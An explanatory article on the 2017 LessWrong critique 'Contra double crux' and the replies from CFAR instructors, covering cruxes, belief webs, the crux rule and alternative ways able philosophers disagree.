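# "Contra double crux": the 2017 LessWrong critique of CFAR's technique for resolving disagreement

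## What double crux is, and how the critique came to be written

Double crux is a technique for two people who disagree. They look for an underlying statement to discuss instead, one that they also disagree about and that would change either person's mind about the original question if that person turned out to be wrong about it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed the technique and was teaching it by October 2015. Much of the public discussion took place on LessWrong, a site whose users want to think more accurately and often call themselves rationalists.

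Some of those users had doubts. In *Contra double crux* (2017), Gregory Lewis, posting as Thrasymachus, argued that shared cruxes are too rare for the search to be worth much, and recommended looking elsewhere for ways to disagree well. CFAR's instructors answered him at length, and the discussion soon widened to how beliefs depend on the reasons behind them and what evidence should convince a teacher that a lesson works.

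### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux for a belief is another belief that supports it, such that changing your mind about the second would change your mind about the first. LessWrong's *Double-Crux* entry gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in, because one thinks there are no crocodiles in the water and the other thinks there are. The first would decide the lake was unsafe if she learned it had crocodiles, and the second would decide it was safe if he learned it had none. The presence of crocodiles is a crux for both of them, which makes it a double crux.

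People use "double crux" to mean both a kind of statement, like the one about crocodiles, and the technique CFAR teaches for finding such statements, which causes some confusion. Someone can think double cruxes are valuable to find and still doubt that the technique finds many.

The standard written account of double crux comes from Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director in 2017. CFAR published it on its site, and the same text appeared on LessWrong that January. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017) uses the example claim that middle school students should wear uniforms. Suppose you believe this claim, A, and your partner does not. The two of you then look for a second statement, B, that you believe and your partner rejects. If B turned out to be false, that would be enough to make you give up A, and if it turned out to be true, that would be enough to make your partner accept A.

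Sabien's candidate for B is that uniforms soften class distinctions, because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. His imaginary partner dismisses this as "optimistic bullshit". Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, the pair can treat B as their new disagreement and look for a C beneath it, then a D, until they reach something they could research or test.

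Once they have found B, the two people share a pair of conditionals:

- If B, then A.
- If not B, then not A.

These are different statements, and a double crux needs both. The first makes B a crux for your partner. The second makes B a crux for you, since it commits you to dropping A if B is false. Each of you can accept the other's conditional fairly easily, because you already believe both B and A and your partner believes neither. Sabien argued that this is progress even before anyone settles whether B is true, because the pair now agree on what the question depends on and can look at the evidence together.

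It is also a lot to agree on. Taken together, the conditionals make A stand or fall with B. A parent who likes uniforms because they are cheap and save arguments at breakfast, as well as for their effect on class distinctions, could not honestly accept the second one. Much of the later dispute is about how many people are in that parent's position. (Thrasymachus moved the letters along by one: in his writing B is the belief in dispute and C is the crux.)

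### The published procedure

Sabien began with how disagreements usually go wrong. People repeat their conclusions more and more loudly, decide that the other person is stupid or biased, or agree to disagree, which avoids conflict but teaches neither of them anything. In a typical argument, he thought, each side guesses at the other's reasons and attacks those guesses while hiding its own reasons. Since each person knows the structure of their own beliefs far better than their opponent does, it would be quicker for both to look inward and report what they find.

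CFAR's handbook turned this into five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. This can be flat opposition or a difference in confidence, as when one person thinks a claim 60% likely and the other thinks it 90% likely.
2. Operationalize it, which means restating it as a specific claim that someone could check. Define the terms, look for a test case, and where possible ask what to do and not what is better in general. It is easier to settle whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday than whether you should be more outgoing.
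3. Seek double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes and then compare lists, or the two can work together, making claims and naming what would make them stop believing those claims.
4. Resonate. Both people spend some time imagining each side of the candidate double crux to be true, and watch for unspoken hesitation. This is a check against false cruxes, the kind that two people settle and then find has moved neither of them.
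5. Repeat.

The third step, the search for cruxes, is the most important, and Sabien admitted that it was where CFAR's teaching was weakest. He wrote that the search involved "some form of magic" that the instructors had not yet pinned down. He also warned that the five steps were incomplete on their own, because CFAR had designed them to go with an hour-long lecture and several practice activities. Eli Tyre, another CFAR instructor, was later blunter in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, declining to endorse the five steps as the best way to steer a conversation. Tyre regarded them as an early attempt to describe moves that are much more complicated in practice.

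Participants need four things before they start. The first is epistemic humility, a readiness to consider that you might be the one who is wrong. The second is good faith, the assumption that people have causes for their beliefs and that you would believe roughly the same in their place. The third is confidence that well-defined questions have true answers, even when nobody can find them (Sabien's example is the number of grasshoppers alive on Earth right now). The fourth is curiosity about the truth, or at least about the other person. CFAR's workshops included specific lectures on humility and good faith, but relied largely on participants absorbing the other two indirectly.

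That list is demanding, and it drew criticism. Two people with all four qualities will probably disagree productively whatever procedure they follow, so it is hard to tell how much the search for cruxes adds.

Critics and defenders also differed over how strictly to read the definition, and Sabien's text gives some support to both. He told readers to keep the ideal of a perfect double crux in mind without worrying about how far their conversation fell short of it. If one person had clear cruxes and the other was floundering, he said, they could work on one side only. If neither could find a single crux, and each instead had something like eight "co-cruxes" of which any five were sufficient, they should say so and carry on in whatever way seemed best. CFAR had therefore noticed that beliefs can have many supports. But Sabien conceded more than it seems, because none of the eight is a crux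 by his own definition, whether he meant that five are enough to sustain the belief or enough to overturn it.

The exposition's subtitle has changed too. The post is now subtitled "A Strategy for Mutual Understanding", though LessWrong still describes it in one place as "A Strategy for Resolving Disagreement". Mutual understanding is easier to achieve. Thrasymachus was arguing against the stronger aim, as his summary describes double crux as a method for resolving disagreement.

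### The autumn of 2017

The argument began while LessWrong was being relaunched. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* had announced that a rebuilt version of the site would open to the public on 20 September 2017. On 28 September, Raymond Arnold, who was helping to build the new site, posted some thoughts under the username Raemon on why double crux had not caught on.

Raemon (2017), in *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, was sympathetic to the technique but puzzled that it had hardly spread beyond the circles directly around CFAR. People seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth. He wondered whether the idea was too subtle to teach any other way, or whether CFAR had not yet taught it well. He also noted that people used the name for both the specific act of finding the point on which both people agree the debate hinges and the whole pattern of behaviour around it. He preferred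 to call the whole pattern "productive disagreement".

He also said that rationalists who tried to practise at meetups had trouble finding anything to disagree about. They already thought alike, or they noticed after a minute's talk that neither of them had a strong view on, say, open borders, or they differed in deep moral intuitions that an evening's conversation wouldn't change. Online there was plenty of disagreement but very little trust. He was bothered most that people he respected, who should have been able to change each other's minds, had disputes that never ended. The one he felt safe naming in public was between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers in the rationalist community. He listed dozens of skills needed for productive disagreement, and said that the length of the list mattered more than its contents because it showed why double cruxing is hard.

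The comments were mixed. One reader was confused that people they respected treated double crux as a key intellectual method, because their own attempts had gone nowhere. Twice they had started with a concrete practical issue and ended up discussing how to add up utility across people, and both times the two parties were already utilitarians. Others replied that this was a success, because if a disagreement really does come down to philosophy, it is better to know. Another commenter never used the technique because it felt like a Big Serious Activity one had to decide to engage in.

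Said Achmiz, a LessWrong user, thought there was nothing to explain, because the description didn't make the benefits clear, there were no public examples of anyone using the technique successfully, and nobody whose opinion he respected had endorsed it. He also counted it against the technique that it came from CFAR. The remark about CFAR caused enough friction that the moderators stepped in, defending his right to criticize but objecting to his phrasing. Sabien offered to discuss Achmiz's doubts with him in public, with only Sabien making the double crux moves. Other readers also asked for examples, and threads for practising productive disagreement followed on 29 September and 2 October.

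### The post and the people who answered it

Thrasymachus, who had worked in public health, posted his critique on 8 October. He had already challenged double crux on theoretical grounds around the time CFAR first proposed it. He said he wrote again because of the friction in the recent threads and the lack of public examples.

He makes three main claims in the post and his long comments beneath it. First, double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ, because considered beliefs usually rest on many considerations, none of them decisive. Second, the ordinary idea of a strong consideration describes how careful people think, and how they should think, better than the idea of a crux does. Third, the evidence that the technique works is mostly instructors' impressions and participants' reports, which is too weak to convince outsiders and should not convince CFAR either.

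Thrasymachus also used Raemon's distinction. He held that the real strengths of double crux come from the virtues it presupposes, such as a collaborative attitude, and that searching for cruxes adds nothing for people who already have those virtues. He thought good philosophers have better ways to disagree.

Four people wrote most of the replies, and their views differed. Tyre, a contractor rather than an employee, taught the double crux class at workshops, ran day-long sessions to test and improve the technique, and had worked on it more over the previous year than anyone else connected with CFAR. Tyre broadly agreed with the post, with the main exception of its claim that disputes rarely come down to a single underlying consideration. In Tyre's experience, this happens more often than one would naively expect.

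Sabien, who had written the text being criticized, was much less happy. His main complaint was that the critics overlooked CFAR's experience of teaching the technique to several hundred people. A commenter posting as "Dan from CFAR", who Thrasymachus understood was responsible for CFAR's evaluation of its own work, suggested setting double crux aside for a while to explain the simpler idea of a crux. In a separate comment, he posted some numbers from workshop participants.

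Vaniver defended the search for cruxes as a way of getting people to stop arguing like lawyers. Thrasymachus seems to have thought Vaniver worked for CFAR, since he referred to Dan as Vaniver's colleague. But *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* lists Vaniver, whose real name is Matthew Graves, as one of the three people behind the site's relaunch, giving part-time support from a different nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This matters a little because Thrasymachus later cited differences between Vaniver's account and the instructors' accounts as evidence that CFAR had no shared understanding of its own technique, and the differences between Tyre, Sabien and Dan are better evidence for that.

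The site's moderators featured the post, praising both the criticism and the discussion it had started, which eventually ran to 67 comments. One reader said the exchange felt like a fight from both sides, and withdrew their vote from the post. Another saw aggression in the original critique too, partly hidden by its formal tone. Thrasymachus apologized for any inflammatory wording and said he had intended none. Sabien also apologized, and edited his first reply to remove italics and soften the accusations. He said he was in a bind, because he normally backed out of a fight by offering to double crux, and in this case the offer might look like a sneaky attempt to win.

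## How often do two people's beliefs turn on the same point?

Thrasymachus thought that two people's beliefs hardly ever depend on the same point, at least on topics that reasonable people argue about for years. His examples were whether God exists, whether the UK's top rate of tax should be higher, and whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is doing good work. He bases his view of each on many considerations, some for and some against, and in many cases he would stay on the same side even without the most important one.

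Belief in God is one example. The evidential argument from evil holds that the suffering in the world makes a good and all-powerful creator unlikely. Thrasymachus found it persuasive, but he expected to remain fairly sceptical even if someone convinced him that it failed, because he had other reasons. A believer who came to accept the argument might likewise go on believing because of other evidence. The two of them could therefore agree about the argument and still disagree about God.

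He suspected that people in this position often agree fairly well about the public arguments but bring different prior opinions to them. These priors come from a mixture of experiences and intuitions that people can't easily share.

### Dense and sparse webs

A belief's web is the network of considerations behind it. The web is dense if many considerations each provide a little of the support, and sparse if a few provide most of it.

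Suppose you start at even odds on a claim, then find six independent considerations in its favour, each of which doubles the odds. You are now at 64 to 1, or 98% confident. If you then learn that one of the six actually halves the odds, you drop to 16 to 1, which is still 94%. The same is true of each of the others, so none of the six is a crux. You would have to be wrong about three of them to return to even odds, and wrong about four to think the claim more likely false than true.

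Someone else could hold the same claim with the same 98% confidence on the strength of one consideration that multiplies the odds by 32, while everything else together only doubles them. Here is how the two webs respond to bad news:

| | Dense web | Sparse web |
|---|---|---|
| All considerations hold | 64 to 1 (98%) | 64 to 1 (98%) |
| The strongest turns out to be worthless | 32 to 1 (97%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
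| The strongest turns out to point the other way | 16 to 1 (94%) | 1 to 16 (6%) |

The sparse web barely has a crux. If you learn that your best reason is worthless, you still lean towards the claim, and you switch sides only if that reason turns out to count against it. Many ordinary discoveries only show that a reason is worthless. For example, learning that school uniforms do nothing about class distinctions removes a reason for having them but doesn't supply a reason to get rid of them.

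A double crux is rarer than a crux because both people must have the same one. Thrasymachus called double cruxes "(roughly) exponentially rarer", which is imprecise, but the two people's chances of having that crux do multiply.

"Contra double crux" claims that real webs of belief are dense, but admits that this is hard to make crisp, since nobody can list all the topics on which reasonable people disagree. It asks readers to examine their own views on abortion or gay marriage and see whether everything depends on one point. It also observes that a single question in philosophy or science usually attracts many relevant arguments, as the theory of evolution has many independent lines of evidence behind it. This second observation is weaker support than it seems, because a scientific literature collects everybody's reasons, and any one person may believe in evolution because of a single good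 biology teacher.

### When a point is a crux for only one person

Even when two people have cruxes, they may not share them. Thrasymachus gives the example of a bet with Carl Shulman, a researcher whose judgement he rates very highly, about whether MIRI was doing good research. The outcome was a crux for Thrasymachus, who expected to come round to a favourable view of MIRI's research if he lost. But he saw no reason why Shulman should adopt an unfavourable view if Shulman lost, since Shulman might have a different crux or need a whole collection of evidence to change his mind.

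One source of this asymmetry is resilience, which is how little you expect new arguments or evidence to change your confidence. Someone who looks for long shots in the hope of an occasional big success may get interested after a few promising signs and stay interested despite a lot of bad news, since most long shots look bad most of the time. A more cautious person will give up after hearing the same bad news, even if the two agree about what it was and how bad it was.

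Tyre accepted nearly all of this. In reply, Tyre wrote that people frequently fail to find a double crux and don't need one to make progress, because single cruxes are very useful. CFAR already taught this in its class. In conversation Tyre mostly used a one-sided approach, partly because it required nothing of the other person, not even knowing that a technique was in use. When two people do find a double crux and settle it, the added benefit is that they share a model of the question as well as an answer to it.

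This position is sensible, but it concedes a fair amount. Sabien's exposition presents finding a shared crux as the goal, with one-sided work as a fallback. If the fallback is what usually happens, the rarity of double cruxes is less of a problem for the technique, and the frequency of single cruxes matters much more. Tyre disagreed with the post about that frequency.

### Are you on the moon?

Tyre's main reply was that a belief can have many supports and still have a crux. For example, Tyre has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in science. But if Tyre found out that the conversation was taking place on the moon, all of those reasons would become irrelevant. They all depend on one background belief about where the conversation is taking place, and disproving that belief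 changes the conclusion without refuting any of the evidence.

Tyre thought that in many disputes that look hopeless, the two people accept each other's evidence but disagree about which evidence matters, because they start from different assumptions, as if one thought they were on the Earth and the other thought they were on the moon. Neither mentions the assumption, because each takes it for granted. One sign of this is that the other person quickly concedes what seems a knock-down argument and doesn't care. In one case, which Tyre had partly fictionalized, someone agreed with all the evidence about the harm global warming would do but still didn't think that cutting emissions was important. They expected things to get so bad that only geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, would be worth doing.

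Another symptom is surprise. In a real conversation about open borders, one person was astonished that the other thought almost as many people would immigrate under open borders as under existing US policy. Tyre called this a full double crux, which the pair resolved using available statistics and a rough calculation.

The moon example shows that you can't tell whether someone has a crux by counting their reasons. In the arithmetic above, the six considerations were independent by stipulation, but real ones often share an assumption. The example shows less about double cruxes, which require the two people to disagree about the assumption too. Nearly every belief depends on background assumptions, such as that you aren't dreaming, and nearly all of them are useless for settling arguments because both sides accept them. Tyre's evidence that people often disagree about such assumptions was a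 handful of cases from experience, and Tyre acknowledged that the pattern might seem common only to someone looking for it.

Thrasymachus had in mind difficult, specialized topics with large literatures, while Tyre was thinking particularly of spontaneous disagreements about what to do between two people with similar goals. Cruxes could plausibly be common in the second group and rare in the first. For example, a couple deciding whether to drive or take the train may well find that the choice depends on the traffic.

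### The argument you haven't heard yet

Another commenter thought Thrasymachus had overlooked a whole class of double cruxes. Suppose your belief rests on many small considerations, and mine rests on one crucial argument that you have never come across. None of your considerations matches my crux, but you also have an implicit crux, which is that no extremely strong argument exists on the other side. If my argument is as good as I think, it would overturn that. Since almost everyone has this implicit crux for almost every belief, the commenter expected double cruxes to turn up pretty regularly.

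Thrasymachus spent some of his youth arguing about God on the internet, where theists and atheists each brought a favorite argument they considered decisive. These debates would count as double cruxes under the commenter's definition, but he wasn't sure they were any good.

He also argued more generally that, on topics experts have studied, the experts who disagree with you have usually heard your decisive argument already. Plenty of economists know about the Laffer curve, the idea that beyond some point higher tax rates bring in less revenue, and support higher top rates anyway. If you think the curve settles the matter, you most likely don't know the rebuttals. And if the experts do regard an argument as decisive, you can look it up. Either way, he thought, reading would be a better use of time than having two amateurs discuss the question.

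This works well for tax policy but badly for questions with no literature, such as whether your colleague should run the next workshop. Even there, the implicit crux does not help the technique much. If I know something important that you don't, I can just tell you, without our searching our beliefs for a point in common.

### Rolling many small points into one

The same commenter also suggested that where a belief does rest on many small pieces of evidence, you can usually summarize them in one broader claim, which can be the crux. A sceptic about God might say, "I'd believe if the argument from evil turned out to be this much weaker and the argument from design this much stronger."

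Thrasymachus agreed that you can construct such a claim, but objected that you can construct a vast number of them. The sceptic would also come to believe in God if the argument from evil were weakened slightly less and the argument from design strengthened slightly more, or if both changed less and a third argument changed as well. Each combination would change the sceptic's mind equally well, so there's no reason to focus the discussion on one in particular.

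In the six-consideration web, you change your mind if any four of the six turn out to point the other way, so 15 different sets of four would change it. With twelve considerations you need seven, and there are 792 such sets. There are even more possibilities when considerations can become a bit weaker or stronger, as they do in practice.

A reader of CFAR's handbook later made a similar complaint more bluntly. Any two people who disagree about A have a trivial double crux, A itself, since each would change their mind about A if shown to be wrong about it. The reader felt that combining most of the reasons for A into one big claim was only slightly less like cheating. People need a crux that is reasonably simple and more basic than A. Combining smaller points into one claim is useful when they have something in common, but otherwise it only puts a list of separate points under one name.

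### One reason that outweighs the rest

Sabien drew three possible belief webs. One was an idealized version, in which a belief rests on a crux. Another was the dense web he took Thrasymachus to be describing. The third also had many supports, but one of them far outweighed the others. He thought that many real webs were of this third kind, and that this was why double crux worked more often than people expected.

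He reasoned that most people usually don't weigh the evidence carefully. In his view, they switch quite suddenly from not believing something to believing it, then reinterpret what they already knew to fit. They add reasons afterwards, because we give more respect to someone with twenty reasons than to someone with one, even if nineteen of the twenty are bad. He gave the example of a man accused of sexual assault who is acquitted because he was provably somewhere else. People still suspect him because of circumstantial details that the alibi has made irrelevant.

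If Sabien is right, the introspection Thrasymachus asks of readers is unreliable, because people who hold a belief for only one reason will sincerely report twenty. The same problem affects the evidence for cruxes, since people who can't tell which reason their belief depends on may name the wrong one when an instructor asks.

Sabien also predicted that regular LessWrong users would get less out of double crux than the average workshop participant, because they try hard to spread their beliefs over many considerations. This is close to Thrasymachus's original claim that careful people seldom have cruxes on difficult topics, though the technique could still be useful to everyone else.

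### Could fifty factors line up by chance?

By the time Tyre wrote *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre thought that double cruxes are common and that most disagreements contain an implicit one. People often object that their belief depends on many small considerations. Tyre had found that double cruxes exist even in these cases, and there was now a theoretical argument for why they should.

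Suppose Alice and Bob disagree strongly about something that depends on 50 factors. Alice thinks most of the factors point one way, and Bob thinks most point the other way. That would be an odd coincidence if the factors were independent. More likely, they differ on some deeper belief that shapes how they read all the factors. Tyre called this the "generating belief" and said that it is the crux.

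This is a good argument for strong disagreements. Suppose separate coin tosses for each person decided whether each factor counted for or against. The chance of 35 or more of the 50 landing on a given side is about 1 in 300. So if Alice has 35 factors in favour, Bob is unlikely to have 35 against by luck alone.

But people can disagree sharply without being so lopsided. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about which way all 50 factors point, but differ slightly and at random about how much each one matters, typically by a factor of 1.4 in the odds. Some of these differences cancel out, but their overall odds typically still differ by a factor of about 11. Alice could then be at 77% and Bob at 23%, with no generating belief for them to find.

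A second gap in the argument is that whatever makes Alice's 50 readings lean the same way may not be a belief. It could be her temperament, her upbringing, or the mix of half-remembered experience that Thrasymachus meant by priors. In that case, Alice couldn't state it as a claim for Bob to dispute, and nobody could check it. Tyre, however, thought there are almost always ways to draw such things out, for example by testing someone's intuition on many varied cases.

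Tyre had a different method for some of these conversations. The pair write down all the key considerations and work through them one at a time, with a firm facilitator to stop them from jumping between topics. This is fairly close to what Thrasymachus recommended.

### From 40% to 5%

In 2017 Sabien said that how much he valued the technique would depend on how often people could find double cruxes. If they could find them in 40–70% of disagreements, he would value it highly. At 25–40% he would value it significantly but not highly, and at 10–25% he would lean towards dropping it. Below 10% he would be confused, presumably because CFAR's experience of teaching it had been so good.

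*Double Crux*, a chapter in CFAR's handbook, says that any given belief is likely to have "at least one crux". In a 2022 comment on the chapter, someone speaking for CFAR's instructors was more cautious, guessing that one reason provides something like 60–90% of the support for a belief perhaps a third of the time. The commenter thought most people would have guessed 5%.

A reader then calculated that if each person has a crux a third of the time, independently of the other, both have one about a ninth of the time. Because the cruxes also have to match, the reader would be surprised if a true double crux were available in more than about 5% of disagreements. The commenter said that this sounded about right, and added that CFAR had come to rely more on the spirit of the technique than on following it literally.

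Five per cent is well inside the range that Sabien had said would confuse him. The figure is rough, since both the estimate of a third and the allowance for matching were guesses. The reader also pointed out that two people's cruxes aren't really independent, though it isn't obvious whether this makes overlap more or less common. Sabien had suggested that a shared culture tends to give people matching or opposite opinions, which would make it more common.

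The reader suspected the opposite. Suppose you think a new café will succeed because it has a good location, a good cook and a low rent, and that it needs all three. Each is a crux for you. Your friend expects it to fail because she thinks the location and the cook are bad and the rent is ruinous. None of these is a crux for her, because she would still expect it to fail even if you proved the cook was excellent. You have a double crux only if exactly one of the three worries her.

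But no adjustment of this kind can justify the higher figures. If people have a crux only a third of the time, double cruxes can't be available more often than that, however well the cruxes match, so Sabien's top band is too high. The 5% is also hard to reconcile with Tyre's view that double cruxes are common, and with the roughly half of workshop participants who reported finding one.

### A measured case

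The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has come closest to measuring this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 22 people spent eight weeks considering whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent track records, whose median initial forecast was 0.1%. The other eleven were worried, with a median of 25%. They and the organizers proposed about 250 cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would be expected to shift people's forecasts the most. The best question for bringing the camps together was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage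 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. (This is the share of one gap that a question would close, and it matches the 5% above only by coincidence.) The questions that mattered most to one camp were mostly not the ones that mattered most to the other.

This was a hard test, because an answer in 2030 is only limited evidence about 2100, and someone who starts at 0.1% can't coherently expect to move very far. The camps differed on what look like Tyre's generating beliefs. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. But nobody could turn these beliefs into a question that would have an answer by 2030.

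The organizers also chose people because they disagreed strongly. In a shorter account, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they remarked that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. More generally, people who have disagreed for years have had plenty of time to find any easy double crux. Tyre's optimism is much easier to believe for an argument that began this morning about what to do this afternoon, because the two sides haven't had that time.

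## Is a crux anything more than a strong consideration?

Thrasymachus doubted that two people who find a crux have found anything new. Careful thinkers already talk about considerations, which make a belief more or less likely, and about some being stronger than others. A consideration is a crux only if losing it would change your mind, and Thrasymachus thought this extra condition made the idea worse.

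### What counts as changing your mind?

Thrasymachus objected to the obvious definition of changing your mind, which is that your credence (your degree of confidence, as a probability) crosses 0.5. He argued that this is rarely the change that matters. Someone who moves from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from disbelief to belief but will probably carry on as before, while moving from 0.51 to 0.99 may lead them to act quite differently even though they stay on the same side. He thought his own view on the existence of God probably differed more from a convinced atheist's than from that of a doubter who leaned slightly towards theism.

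In the AI forecasting project run by Rosenberg and colleagues, for example, both camps thought a catastrophe by 2100 would probably not happen, but they still disagreed widely about how likely it was.

Sabien's instructions had allowed for this by covering people who differ only in confidence. The disputed belief might be "atheism is almost certain", and the crux might be "the argument from evil is overwhelming". Thrasymachus replied that phrases like "almost certain" are too vague for two people to agree on what would move someone into or out of that category. You could instead count any change in credence as a change of mind, but then every consideration would be a crux.

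Probabilities are less fuzzy than words, but they make it obvious that the line between a crux and a strong consideration is arbitrary. In the dense web of six considerations, finding that any one of them pointed the other way lowered your confidence from 98% to 94%. All six are therefore cruxes if the disputed belief is "this is at least 95% likely", but none would be if the threshold were 90%.

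### The crux rule

Thrasymachus also argued that cruxes, taken literally, put a limit on how confident anyone can be. Call the belief B and its crux C. His derivation has three steps:

1. If not C, then not B. This is how he put the definition of a crux into logic.
2. Therefore, if B, then C.
3. Therefore P(C) is at least P(B), because C is true in every case where B is true, and may be true in other cases as well.

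The crux rule is therefore that nobody should be more confident of a belief than of any of its cruxes. He imagined someone who is 90% confident that raising taxes is bad, and whose crux is that it would cause a recession, which they think is 60% likely. That leaves a 40% chance of no recession, in which case they wouldn't think the tax rise was bad. So they should give at least a 40% chance that it isn't bad, but they give only 10%.

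A belief with several cruxes can't be more probable than the least probable of them, and it will usually be a good deal less probable, because all of them have to be true. Ordinary considerations don't limit a belief's probability this way. For example, you can be more confident in atheism than in the argument from evil if you have other reasons for being an atheist.

Thrasymachus saw that this gave him a way to test whether people who say they have found cruxes really have. You ask them for their credence in the belief and their credence in the crux, and see whether the first is ever higher. When he suggested this to Dan, Dan said that CFAR couldn't collect the data just then and that he wasn't sure he disagreed with the prediction. Thrasymachus later turned it into a bet. He offered 5 to 1 that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by CFAR alumni, or by any other careful reasoners CFAR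 thought understood the idea, would break the rule. At those odds, the bet was worth making only if he was at least 83% sure.

### Does the rule hold?

The derivation is valid, but its first step is stronger than the definition. "If not C, then not B" means that B is never true when C is false. "If I stopped believing C, I would stop believing B" is a claim about you, and it can hold even if B has a fair chance of being true when C is false. The size of the limit depends on what exactly "changing one's mind" means, although Thrasymachus wrote that nothing in his argument depended on this.

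Your credence in B is an average over the two possibilities:

P(B) = P(B given C) × P(C) + P(B given not-C) × P(not-C)

If B must be false whenever C is false, the last term is zero and the crux rule follows. If C being false only lowers the probability of B to below 0.5, the limit is looser, and P(B) has to be below 0.5 + 0.5 × P(C).

For example, you might think there's a 60% chance that your friend will finish work early. If she does, she'll almost certainly come to dinner (98%), and if she doesn't, she might still come (40%). Overall, you should be about 75% confident that she'll come. Her finishing early is a crux in the ordinary sense, since you would stop expecting her if you heard she was working late. But you are more confident that she'll come (75%) than that she'll finish early (60%), which breaks the crux rule.

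The person in the tax example is too confident even for the looser limit. With a 60% credence in the crux, that limit on the belief is 80%, and they are at 90%. To be that confident, they would have to remain at least 75% sure that the tax rise was bad even after learning that it wouldn't cause a recession, so they are mistaken about having a crux.

This makes the bet less informative than Thrasymachus supposed, because it would count the dinner guest, the tax opponent and people who are just careless with probabilities as the same kind of failure. He partly allowed for carelessness by inviting readers to adjust their numbers until they obeyed the rule, and to notice whether this felt like correcting a mistake. A more direct test would be to also ask how confident you'd be of the belief if you learned that the proposed crux was false. If you'd still be well above 50%, it isn't a crux.

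The rule also loosens when you would have to stop believing more than one thing to change your mind. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* distinguishes single cruxes from conjunctive ones, where you would give up a belief if you stopped believing two other things, but not if you stopped believing only one. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre called conjunctive cruxes common. A reader who had been through CFAR's training replied that the training had completely ignored the possibility, though the technique often worked anyway.

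Suppose you are 60% confident of each of two independent claims, and would give up B only if both were false. Even on the strict reading, you could be up to 84% confident of B. With five such claims, the limit is about 99%, so the rule hardly constrains you, and the "crux" is most of a dense web of considerations.

### Cruxes by degree

CFAR's defenders mostly didn't insist on the strict definition. Dan wrote that being a crux is a matter of degree. Dropping from 90% confidence to 60% is a smaller change of mind than dropping to 10%, but a larger one than dropping to 85%. He said the word "crux" suggests a sharp boundary that doesn't exist, but that treating the boundary as sharp is a good enough approximation and easier to learn.

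He also thought a typical belief has many cruxes. His example was Ron, who wants to raise the UK's top rate of tax by five percentage points. Ron thinks that there is too much inequality, that a small rise would do the economy little harm, and that extra government spending does some good. If he changed his mind about any of these, he would drop the proposal. He has countless other cruxes, such as his belief that he isn't dreaming, but they're too dull to come to mind.

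Thrasymachus didn't think Ron was typical. He thought it wouldn't be crazy for Ron to stop worrying about inequality and still want the higher rate for other reasons. The crux rule would also limit how confident Ron could be. If the three cruxes are independent and he is 80% sure of each, he can be at most 51% sure that raising the rate is a good idea. Even if he would still be 50% sure when any of them were false, he could only reach 76%.

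Vaniver made a point similar to Dan's, using pizza as an example. Suppose you think the group should order pizza for twelve reasons, none of them decisive. You can still pick out the reason that would most change the odds if it turned out to be false, then check whether the other person disagrees with you about it. Vaniver said that the ideal of a crux that completely changes your mind "degrades gracefully" into this.

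Vaniver couldn't predict whether Thrasymachus would accept this as double crux, and Thrasymachus rejected it. He objected that the reason that would move you most need not be a crux, and that finding it isn't "double" because you can do it without comparing beliefs with anyone. The second objection seems unfair, because Vaniver had included the other person's view in choosing what to discuss. But the first is right. When a belief rests on twelve interconnected reasons, the strongest may be only slightly stronger than the rest, and settling it will then barely change your view.

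The forecasting project went further in Vaniver's direction, since a question could rank as a top crux there while moving forecasts only slightly. In one of the organizers' illustrations, a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. That figure would rise to 3.37% if some event happened, which has a 20% chance, and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The sceptic is 80% confident that the event won't happen and 99% confident that there will be no catastrophe, which exceeds even the looser limit of 90%. Whether the event will happen may well be a good question to ask about AI, but Thrasymachus would have called it a consideration rather than a crux.

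Thrasymachus also pointed out that CFAR's own people disagreed about how many cruxes a belief has. Sabien had written that there is surprisingly often one, while Dan thought there were usually many. The number matters because it determines whether you should keep looking after finding the first crux. The two claims are easier to reconcile than Thrasymachus allowed. Sabien was talking about the reason that matters most, and Dan was counting everything that has to be true for the belief to survive. A belief can have one main reason and many background conditions. But a learner who hears both claims expressed in terms of "cruxes" still won't know when to stop looking.

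### How able philosophers disagree

Thrasymachus thought a better method already existed. He knew some exceptionally able philosophers, and had watched them argue and sometimes joined in. Roughly, this is what they do:

1. They notice that their credences in some belief differ considerably.
2. Each offers the considerations that seem to push hardest towards a higher or lower credence.
3. They rank these by how sensitive the credence is to each one, taking into account how far they disagree about it and how resilient their views on it are.
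4. They discuss the considerations in that order, moving on when the next one looks more productive, for as long as they have time.

The philosophers' approach differs most clearly from double crux when they have a double crux and decide not to discuss it. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties, may know that their disagreement about euthanasia depends on which theory is right. They also know that neither will change theories in one conversation, so they discuss something less fundamental.

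An example with invented numbers shows why this is sensible. Suppose giving up utilitarianism would lower your confidence in your view on euthanasia by 70 percentage points, but there's only a 1% chance that tonight's discussion will make you give it up. The expected change is 0.7 points. Now suppose a smaller consideration would move you by 10 points, and there's a 25% chance you'll change your mind about it. Its expected change is 2.5 points.

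The philosophers don't expect to settle whether God exists, and they don't need to find a shared crux either. An atheist can attack the idea that free will explains why God permits evil, while the theist attacks the atheist's denial of objective moral facts to prepare for a moral argument for God.

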